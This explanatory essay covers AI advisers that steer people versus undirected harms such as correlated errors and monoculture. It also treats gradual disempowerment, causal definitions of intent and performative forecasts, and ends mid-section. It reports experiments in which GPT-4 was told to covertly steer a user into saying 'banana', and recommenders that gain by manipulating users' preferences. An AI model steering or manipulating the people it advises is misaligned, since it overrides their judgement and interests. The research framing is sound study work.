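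Trust may matter more than persuasive skill. The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives leave most or all of their big decisions to AI systems. Executives who accept advice without examining it have in effect lowered their thresholds, so an adviser with an objective would need much less skill to steer them. This argument is close to Gwern's point about route planners, and it doesn't require AI to be better than people at forecasting or persuasion.

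### What would settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be hard to defend if AI systems kept beating trained teams by a wide margin at forecasting political events, given the same information. The same would be true if AI systems were clearly better than skilled people at getting others to act seriously against their own interests, when those others had time to think and could ask somebody else. The people in both comparisons would have to work without the AI, because otherwise their results would improve as the AI did. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, already calls its predictions on forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". Results on changes of opinion where people lose nothing would count for less, since Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion concerns people acting against their own interests.

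Evidence against Yudkowsky's side is harder to specify, because its strongest claims are about systems far more capable than any that exist. It would count against those claims if more capable models, given more information about each person, stopped getting better at changing high-stakes decisions, or if their advantage disappeared whenever people could consult a second adviser whose answers the first could not predict. But if the advantage kept growing despite such second opinions, these systems would be gaining more and more control through advice alone.

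## The case that undirected influence is dangerous too

An adviser without an objective has no reason to steer the official, however well it could predict her. It can still do her city a lot of harm, because undirected effects aren't always random and don't always cancel out.

### Four kinds of undirected harm

The marriage in the shelter and the war that followed are random effects, but random effects can add up to a predictable total. If hospitals asked an AI adviser 10 million questions a year, and it gave a wrong dose once in every 100,000 answers with no pattern to its mistakes, about 100 patients would get a wrong dose each year, give or take 20. Nobody could predict which patients they would be.

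A consistent bias doesn't average out, so the adviser that overestimates storm surges by half a metre will still be half a metre too high on average after a thousand storms. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an apparently unintended bias in three language models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Spiro asked each model for the probability of "yes" on 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers had since become known. All three overestimated it, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests that the models inherited their biases from human writing, because forecasters on the site made similar errors before ChatGPT came out. This is weak evidence because the comparison uses averages for only five topics.

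A shared error can happen without any overall bias. If forty coastal cities use one adviser that overestimates storms as often as it underestimates them, its mistakes balance over the years. But when it underestimates a storm, it does so for all forty cities at once. LawZero's guarantee does not cover honest mistakes like this one.

An accurate answer can also do harm because of who reads it. If the adviser publishes a correct list of the districts that will be empty by midnight, burglars can use it. The adviser would have published the same list if there were no burglars, so only the burglars intend the harm. The calculation about the flood defences and the 40 questions is not reassuring here, because a saboteur may not need any particular sequence of answers. He can choose his own questions, and he may learn where to strike from true answers about pumps and valves. Removing the adviser's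 aims does not stop him, so somebody has to control what it tells people.

### Ten advisers or one

Suppose a council asks ten advisers whether a levee will hold, and goes with the majority. Each adviser is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least six are wrong together, making the majority wrong, is about 3 in a million. But if all ten copy the same model, the council still hears ten opinions, and the majority is wrong whenever the model is, which is 5% of the time.

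Copying doesn't make any single adviser less accurate. Over 1,000 questions, the ten advisers give about 500 wrong answers whether their errors are independent or copied. Independent errors are spread over about 400 questions, and the other advisers outvote nearly all of them. Copied errors fall on 50 questions, and all ten advisers get those wrong. Sharing a model therefore does extra harm when people rely on the advisers to check one another, or when simultaneous failures are worse than separate ones. For example, ten cities that flood in different years can lend each other rescue boats, but they can't if they all flood on the same night. When the harm from each error simply adds up, as when each wrong answer sends one household on a wasted drive inland, sharing a model doesn't make the total worse.

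Even a little copying removes most of the protection. Suppose a common fault makes all ten advisers wrong 1 time in 100, and they otherwise err independently, with each adviser's overall error rate at 5%. The majority is then wrong about 1 time in 100, several thousand times as often as with fully independent advisers, although the common fault causes only a fifth of each adviser's mistakes.

### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

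People who worry about reliance on a single algorithm often call it monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one variety everywhere, which lets a single disease destroy the whole crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this reliance can do harm even in ordinary conditions, without a shock comparable to a crop disease.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both firms can use. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

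For example, let three candidates be worth 200, 100 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. For the human evaluators, every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. For the algorithm, every such pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.46. The algorithm therefore puts the best candidate first about 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a human. The average value of a firm's hire depends on what both firms do:

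| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it, and each ends up with 123.6 instead of the 124.1 it would have had if neither had. The loss comes from the firm that hires second, which has to take the algorithm's second choice instead of getting an independent ranking of whoever is left. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, this can happen however good the human evaluators are: there is always some algorithm more accurate than they are that both firms would adopt, even though both would do better if neither did.

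The loss in this example is less than half a per cent, and it disappears if the algorithm is slightly better. The theorem proves that the harm is possible, but not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open how bad the loss could be in other models.

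### How similar the models' mistakes are

Real AI systems fall somewhere between exact copies and fully independent systems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how alike models' mistakes are, using two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 language models and the other from 349. In the smaller collection, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have produced agreement a third of the time. In the larger collection, where most questions had nine wrong options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that the problem may get worse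 as models improve.

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure also doesn't account for how often two models are wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the number of questions on which both models give the same wrong answer by the number that at least one of them misses. Suppose two models each miss 20 questions out of 100, but only 4 of those are the same, and they choose the same wrong option on all 4. Kim and colleagues' measure gives 100%. The newer measure gives 4 out of 36, or 11%, which is a better guide to whether a second model is worth consulting.

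Having the models vote is a more direct test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models in the panel may explain part of that gap. But if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick that model's answer.

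Spiro found that his three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. At that correlation, averaging the three forecasts reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. He cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so averaging three people's forecasts would reduce error roughly as much as averaging two independent ones. But the 0.77 overstates how much the models share a fault, because all sensible forecasters look wrong together when something unlikely happens.

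Spiro also checked whether human forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT's release. He found no movement beyond what new evidence would explain, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus users were also much better forecasters than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers.

The consequences of similar mistakes depend on the setting. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job. In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Of the arrangements that used language models, a single shared model gave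 the firms the worst hires, but the applicants who were hired liked their jobs better, because the few whom the model favoured could choose among several offers. The firms did best with the newest models, whose accuracy more than made up for the similarity of their mistakes.

Models might also narrow the range of what people write or think of, even if none of their suggestions is wrong. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that different language models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's answers did. They also cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that a model's code was less varied than the code it had learned from, and that adjusting the model's randomness didn't fix this. Both findings concern models' output. Whether users' ideas also narrow depends on how readily people accept the suggestions.

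### Harm that comes from incentives

So far the harm has come from particular answers or from the people who use them. AI could also do harm by changing the situation in which people make decisions. In 2019, most analysts divided the risks of AI into misuse, where people use it unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued that both categories focus too much on the last step before the harm, and proposed a structural perspective that also covers how a technology changes people's incentives.

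The main example of dangerous undirected influence is the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a war. Others dispute this, but if the first group is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe while working as intended. AI could have a similar effect by helping one country find another's missile submarines. In a crisis, the second country might attack first for fear of losing them, even if no AI took part in the fighting.

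Incentives can also make AI itself more dangerous. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, it had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest looking for structural causes by asking whether the risk would have been much the same if one person had acted differently. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. Structural causes also make it hard to say who should be liable.

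Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, extends this kind of reasoning to the collapse of civilisation. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken economic, political and military systems until a shock they could once have survived causes irreversible collapse. Her scenario for 2040 combines manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Many of these events are deliberate, but nobody aims at the collapse. The scenario is a thought experiment and gives no probability. Its most important assumption is that the disruptions make each other worse faster than societies recover. Failures do spread like this through power grids and financial markets, but it is much less clear that they would spread through a whole civilisation.

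*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI seeking power. Machines would become competitive alternatives to people in almost everything, including work, decisions, art and companionship. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to look after them even if it doesn't care about them. If machines did the work, that reason would weaken, and voters might have little other leverage. This could happen even if each decision to replace a worker or consult a machine made sense for the person making it.

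### Whether people would notice and correct it

Those who think steering is the greater danger reply that undirected harms don't resist correction. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. When a harm is passive, he finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct it before it threatened human existence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same contrast between oil spills and AIs with goals of their own.

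Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the gradual scenarios on other grounds. He argues that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. People threatened by new technology have often organised against it, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811–12 to the screenwriters who recently went on strike over AI. He expects serious conflict rather than a quiet loss of human power.

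How quickly people notice a harm depends on what they can compare it with. Tide gauges would reveal the half-metre bias after a few storms. A shared error is harder to spot beforehand, because the first warning is often disagreement among advisers, and advisers that share an error don't disagree about it. Using one model to check another may not help. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Slow changes are even harder to notice, because if every city consults the adviser for twenty years, people will have no city left in which to see how officials develop without it.

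People can't always correct a problem they have noticed. Either of the two hiring firms could understand the problem and still lose if it alone went back to its own evaluator, since its average hire would fall from 123.6 to 122.9. They would have to switch back together. A regulator could arrange that within one country, but, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out, no comparable authority exists between countries.

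Resistance may also fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that sunk costs and routines can lock a society into its early choices. He also expects companies and workers who depend on AI to defend it. In Kasirzadeh's account of surveillance, resistance makes matters worse because governments respond with more surveillance. And if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would also lose the means of correction, since employers who don't need workers have little to fear from a strike.

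On the other hand, people with honest and capable advisers could ask where these trends were leading and how to change them, which the Luddites couldn't do. This would help only if the advisers didn't all miss the same problem and people still had enough power to act on the answer.

An adviser that causes harm without steering toward it won't adapt to keep the harm going, but the people and institutions around it sometimes will. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a forum post by Andrew Critch, describes processes, such as wars and economies, that continue no matter which agents carry out each part. If one company withdraws a harmful product, another may sell a similar one. Some of these cases do involve steering, such as when a vendor keeps whichever version of its adviser customers rely on most, even if nobody at the company wants the coast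 to lose its own forecasters.

Without such selection, an undirected harm won't resist correction, but people may still not have time to correct it. If forty cities get the same mistaken advice to stay put on the night of a storm, everyone will know about the error by morning, and the model's makers could fix it before the next storm, but the people who stayed will already have been caught in the flood.

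## What makes an effect intended: definitions in causal models

If forty cities flood because of an adviser's answer, it may be hard to tell from outside whether the adviser wanted the flooding or made an honest mistake. The flooding was intended if it helps explain why the adviser gave that answer. The informal test is to change how the world responds to an answer and see whether the answer changes. This test is hard to apply when a system has several aims, or when it foresees a harm and goes ahead anyway. Some researchers have therefore turned it into a calculation on a causal model, which settles whether each effect was intended as long as everyone accepts the model.

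### Decisions as graphs

Most of this work uses structural causal influence models, which consist of variables joined by arrows. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a system that recommends videos to a user. The user's taste (comedy or drama, equally likely) is a chance variable, and so is whether he watches. The video the system shows him (comedy, drama or something addictive) is a decision variable. The system's score is a utility variable, worth 1 if he watches and 0 if he doesn't. Arrows run from his taste and the video to whether he watches, and from there to the score. Another arrow, from his taste to the decision, means that the system can base its choice on his taste.

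Every variable except the decision has a rule that computes its value from the variables pointing to it and some randomness from outside the model. Here, the user watches if the video matches his taste or is addictive. A setting is one possible outcome of all the randomness, so this model has two settings, one for each taste. A policy is the recommender's rule for choosing a video. Given a policy and a setting, we can work out the value of every variable. We can also replace a rule, for example by making the user watch whatever appears, and work out what would have happened.

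Two policies get a perfect score: always showing what the user likes and always showing something addictive. A recommender that always showed comedy would score 0.5 on average.

### Reasons for acting

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that someone who intends an outcome would not have acted if the action had made no difference to it. To check this, they hold the relevant variable at the value the action would give it, whatever the agent does. If some other action is then at least as good for the agent, affecting that variable was the agent's reason for acting.

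The definition allows sets of variables because people often have more than one reason for an action. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him, and going to jail is worth −200. Suppose he has a 10% chance of going to jail, so planting the bomb is worth 80 on average. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb. The same is true of Sibella, so neither death seems to be his reason when considered alone. If both were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and Louis would stay at home, so he intends to affect both.

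Now suppose Louis cares only about Rufus's death, which is worth 100 to him because it brings him an inheritance. He would stay at home if both victims were going to die anyway, but also if only Rufus were. The definition requires the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would have been enough to change his mind. This leaves Sibella out, so her death is a side effect.

Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on which alternative actions we consider. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both effects. If the alternative is another job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have had the money either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of alternatives to whoever builds the model, and suggest comparing the action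 with doing nothing, with what people expected, or with what society considers the moral choice.

### Outcomes in particular circumstances

This identifies the variables an agent wanted to affect, but not the values it wanted them to have. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation for lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, she didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose that an agent intends the best value it considers possible. This works for the surgeon, but Ward and colleagues show that it can fail when the best value depends on luck.

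Suppose the recommender's score is the number of hours watched. Most users watch for an hour if they like the video, but one in ten falls asleep with the app running and appears to watch for eight. The recommender can't make anyone fall asleep. Eight hours is still the best possible value, so by the 2018 definition the recommender intends that outcome even though it can't influence it. It doesn't intend the one hour, although it chose the video to get that hour.

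Ward and colleagues repair this by considering outcomes in particular settings. Informally, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good. To state this exactly, let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative. Let *Y* be a set of variables, and *W* the settings in which we guarantee their values. The agent intends those values in those settings if, for some alternative,

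**E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π̂, with *Y* held in *W* at the values π would give it]**

and no smaller choice of *Y* or *W* would satisfy the inequality. E[*U*] is the average score over all settings. Outside *W*, the variables in *Y* take whatever values they would naturally have under π̂.

In the original version of the example, suppose the recommender always shows addictive videos and the alternative is to show only comedy:

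| | User likes comedy | User likes drama | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always addictive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always comedy, with watching guaranteed for comedy lovers | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always comedy, with watching guaranteed for drama lovers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If drama lovers were guaranteed to watch, "always comedy" would be as good as "always addictive", so the recommender intends drama lovers to watch. Comedy lovers would have watched under either policy, so they need no guarantee and the minimality condition excludes them. It also excludes the sleeping users, because no policy would have changed their eight hours.

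If the alternative is instead to show each user what he likes, both policies already score 1, so no outcome needs to be guaranteed and the addictive recommender has no intended outcome relative to that alternative. The definition therefore doesn't capture what is wrong with the addictive recommender. Compared with "always comedy", the helpful recommender and the addictive one both intend drama lovers to watch. The model would need another variable to distinguish them, such as a craving that only addictive videos produce.

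Adding variables can have a less welcome effect on which outcomes count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a runaway trolley that an agent diverts onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him, because the trolley would have stopped even if he had survived. If one variable covers both, the agent intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate if the agent can't imagine the man surviving.

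They also describe a student who studies because she wants good grades and the job they will get her, and who would have studied for either. She would stop studying if she were guaranteed the grades, since they would also get her the job, but not if she were guaranteed only the job, because she would still want the grades. By the definition, she therefore doesn't intend to get the job. Ward and colleagues' inequality gives the same result for this model. Adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades fixes the problem, but nobody would think of adding it without already knowing what the answer should be. Whoever draws the graph for an AI system can similarly affect whether the system turns out to have intended a harm.

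### Paths to the score

The arrows in a causal model can be enough to show that an effect wasn't intended. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. Guaranteeing the outcome changes nothing if the decision can't affect it, and the agent has no reason to care about the outcome if it can't affect the agent's utility. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because no arrows lead from it to his utility.

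A causal path from an answer through an effect to the score makes it possible that the effect is intended, but doesn't establish that it is. Suppose the storm adviser's score is the number of deaths, and lower is better. If it says "evacuate", five people die, two of them in the traffic jam. If it says "stay", a hundred die. The jam is on a path from the answer to the score because it kills people. But guaranteeing the jam would make "stay" even worse, so the adviser doesn't intend the jam. Guaranteeing that the districts empty would reduce the deaths under "stay" to five, the same as under "evacuate", so it does intend the evacuation. If its score were petrol sales on the inland road, guaranteeing the jam could make "stay" just as good as "evacuate", in which case it would intend the jam too.

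Ward and colleagues' path criterion is the same one that *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) had proved for instrumental control incentives. A task creates such an incentive for a variable if, whichever optimal policy the agent follows, some extra choice that affected the world only through that variable would change the agent's expected score. The incentive is a property of the task, whereas an intention belongs to a particular policy, which may not be optimal.

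Everitt and colleagues distinguish a control incentive from the value of controlling a variable. A recommender that earns clicks would benefit from choosing what opinions its users had when they arrived, but it can't change those opinions, so it has no control incentive over them. It can affect the opinions users have after reading its posts. Emotional users might be easier to predict, for example, so it may have an incentive to show posts that make people emotional.

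Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to reward the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model, trained on how people respond to single posts, predicts whether each user would have clicked with his original opinions. The recommender still gains by choosing posts that suit him, but changing his opinions no longer helps. This works only if the predictions leave out the effects of earlier posts. They also warn that the arrows don't show how strong an incentive is, and that somebody has to know the causal structure before drawing them.

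### Removing the reason but keeping the effect

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this remedy. The designers choose a part of the world that they don't want the agent to use, such as users' preferences. They estimate how that part would have developed under some default behaviour, and score the agent as if it had developed that way, whatever the agent did. The agent can still affect users' preferences, but doing so doesn't improve its score.

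In a small demonstration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. Going the long way scores 1 point. The short way scores 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent does so. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the score as if the person stayed on the path, so pushing him is useless and the agent goes the long way. If he ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. When they made the agent choose a random action 10% of the time, it sometimes knocked him into the river by accident and then took the short way, even though it had no reason to push him.

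A simulated recommender gave a similar result on a larger scale. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. Good recommendations also made users visit more often, which Farquhar and colleagues considered a fair way to gain influence, so they removed only the incentive to change preferences. Averaged over 100 runs, preferences still drifted, but less than under ordinary training, and the recommender lost little accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics, which strengthens their interest in those topics whether or not that effect is intended.

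Farquhar and colleagues say that removing an AI's incentive to steer a protected part of the world is enough only when that part is stable, meaning that undirected influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already hear from many sides, but they consider proving stability an open problem. Their method converts steering into undirected influence, so its safety depends on how harmful that influence is.

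The method is also hard to apply when decisions have effects over several steps, because experiments alone can't separate the effect along one path from the effect along others. Designers then need a simulation or further assumptions. Someone must also decide which parts of the world to protect, which is partly a moral question.

A more basic problem for the storm adviser is that it can save lives only by changing what the official does, whereas a recommender can find videos that people already like without changing their tastes. If the adviser's designers scored it as if the official would act the same way whatever it said, every answer would get the same score. They could score it on accuracy instead, but that would remove the reason to manipulate her only if her response couldn't affect whether the forecast came true.

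### Side effects the agent foresaw

Bob knew that the fire would destroy Alice's car, so many people would hesitate to call the destruction unintentional. The law has a separate category for such effects, called oblique intent. Drawing mainly on English criminal law, Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, distinguishes direct intent, where the agent aims at a result, from oblique intent, where the result is an almost certain side effect of something else the agent aims at. In his main example, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He directly intends to get the money, and he directly intends the explosion because it is a necessary step towards getting it. He doesn't aim to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will die if the bomb explodes, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

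Ashton then supposes that the bomb is unreliable and probably won't explode. The deaths are no longer almost certain, but the man still obliquely intends them, because they are almost certain if his plan succeeds. Otherwise, people could escape a finding of intent by choosing plans that were unlikely to work. The same holds if the police have secretly sold him a fake bomb, because intent depends on his own estimate of what would happen.

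The definition of oblique intent needs an exception for agents trying to prevent the harm they cause. In an example Ashton takes from the legal writer J. C. Smith, a father knows that throwing his child from a burning building will cause serious injury, but does it because the child would otherwise die. Smith argued that someone whose purpose is to avoid a result can't obliquely intend it.

The storm adviser didn't directly intend the traffic jam, but it obliquely intended the jam if an evacuation was almost certain to cause one. This partly settles the earlier dispute about whether it intended the jam or merely accepted it. If engineers widened the inland road, an adviser that wanted a jam would look for another way to cause one, while an adviser that only accepted the jam would not try to bring it back. Direct intent is therefore better for predicting whether a harm will return after people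 fix its cause, and it corresponds more closely to steering. Oblique intent matters more for blame, because the adviser knew what would happen, but it doesn't settle liability, which also depends on legal causation.

Ashton's own definition of direct intent blurs this distinction. Under it, an agent aims at a result if it wants the result or could have done something less likely to cause it. The adviser could have said "stay", which would have been less likely to cause a jam. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes the jam directly intended as long as the adviser could foresee and observe it. Ashton defends the second condition on the grounds that courts can't observe a defendant's aims and have to infer them from his choices. But the condition would make most foreseen side effects directly intended, so few would be left to count as obliquely intended.

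He expects algorithms to be easier to judge in one respect, because experts can look inside them and check what they predicted. But some systems trained by reinforcement learning choose actions without explicitly predicting the results, so there may be no forecast of the jam to find.

### Testing for intent from behaviour

Real AI systems don't come with a graph of their beliefs and aims, so Ward and colleagues also define intent by behaviour. If a system changes what it does when we guarantee an outcome, that is evidence that it intended the outcome. The minimality condition still applies. They prove that this test agrees with their original definition for an ideal agent, which responds optimally to every change in its circumstances and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

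They apply the test to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and collects a coin. In the usual levels, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on these levels, it still ran to the end. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change its behaviour, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for running right. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it. By the test, this agent did intend to get the coin, though in the usual levels both agents would have looked as if they were trying to get it.

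To test language models, Ward and colleagues guaranteed an outcome by adding a sentence to the conversation. In one test, a user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew an aspirin, provided he wasn't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the first answer was intended to get him medical help.

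In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If he had already mentioned a banana, it simply agreed that a banana was a good choice. If he mentioned an apple, it praised apples but kept hinting at bananas. The apple case is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 wasn't just reacting to the name of any fruit. In a further version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and moved on to "banana" once he had said "monkey". Getting him to say "monkey" was thus an intended step towards getting him to say "banana".

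The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated it, but refused when he added that he already knew how to make C-4. Guaranteeing the user's knowledge had changed GPT-4's behaviour, so by the test, it had translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4. In that case, it resembles a man who plans to kill his uncle and, on the way to his house, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding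 harm and less to being helpful. If so, they say, it may have taught the user intentionally.

The first explanation seems more likely, but the experiment doesn't show which is right, because the added sentence both guaranteed that the user knew how to make C-4 and revealed the text's subject to GPT-4. A better test would also include a sentence that names C-4 without saying that the user can make it. If GPT-4 also refused in that case, the user's existing knowledge would not explain the refusal.

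The same difficulty affects any test that changes the world only by telling a model about the change, because every added sentence also conveys other information. Language models' answers can also change with small differences in wording. These were single demonstrations on a model that newer ones have replaced, so they are more useful as illustrations of the test than as evidence of what current systems intend. The definition can also ascribe intent to anything that adapts to a change, and it is most meaningful for systems that behave like rational agents over a wide range of changes.

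### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

A test for intent applies to one outcome at a time. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how far a system's behaviour as a whole resembles the pursuit of a goal. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to ascribe goals to something when this helps to predict what it does. The measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, uses a model of an agent that favours a given goal to some degree but is otherwise as random as possible. It compares how well this model predicts the system's choices with how well random guessing does.

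For example, suppose a system repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which serves the goal. If it always takes that option, knowing the goal is enough to predict every choice, and the measure is 1 bit per choice. If it takes that option half the time, knowing the goal doesn't help predict its choices, and the measure is 0. If it takes that option three times out of four, the measure is only about 0.19, because the predictions are wrong a quarter of the time. MacDermott and colleagues also extend the measure to cases where nobody knows the goal in advance.

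The measure depends on observing the system in situations where different goals would lead to different choices. In the usual CoinRun levels, an agent would run right whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the end, so it could score highly for either goal unless the coin is moved.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare a system with policies that are optimal or nearly optimal for various reward functions. They had to adapt the method for more complicated tasks, and describe it as a "general guideline" rather than a strict formula. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes a more sceptical view. The definitions of intent give that view some support, since whether an effect counts as intended also depends on which variables and alternatives the modeller chooses.

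A system can score highly for goal-directedness without steering anyone. An adviser that always gave the most accurate flood forecast would score highly for the goal of accuracy, however officials responded. To detect steering, researchers would have to choose a goal beyond the answer itself, such as how many people leave their homes, and include officials like the sceptic who clears only half of any list.

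## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even an adviser that aims only at accuracy can have a reason to steer people, because people react to forecasts. The adviser can make a forecast accurate either by predicting the world better or by giving an answer that moves the world towards the prediction.

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski explored this in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), in which people at a company argue about what their forecasting machine will do, and none of them turns out to be entirely right. An intern worries that several different forecasts would each come true if the machine announced them, so it would have to choose among them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its answers to be more like past observations, so it might cycle through forecasts without ever settling on a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares it to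 a prediction market, where traders profit from events that nobody else expected and so have a reason to cause some.

### Forecasts that come true once announced

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges him more interest, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also undermine itself. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a forecast of a disease's spread that looks wrong in hindsight because officials acted on it. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) adds that it is often hard to know in advance whether a prediction will fulfil or defeat itself.

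A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people have heard it and reacted. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the idea to two 1954 papers, one by Grunberg and Modigliani and one by Simon, which answered earlier claims that nobody could make correct public predictions about society. Their argument can be shown on a square graph, with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. A curve that runs from the left edge to the right without jumps must meet the diagonal at least once, possibly several times, and every meeting point is a fixed point.

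Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail this year. If the estimate is below 30%, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 20%. If it is 30% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance becomes 99%. Only two estimates would be correct once printed, 20% and 99%. Printing 50%, for example, would cause a run that raised the true chance to 99%.

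### Why accuracy can favour a collapse

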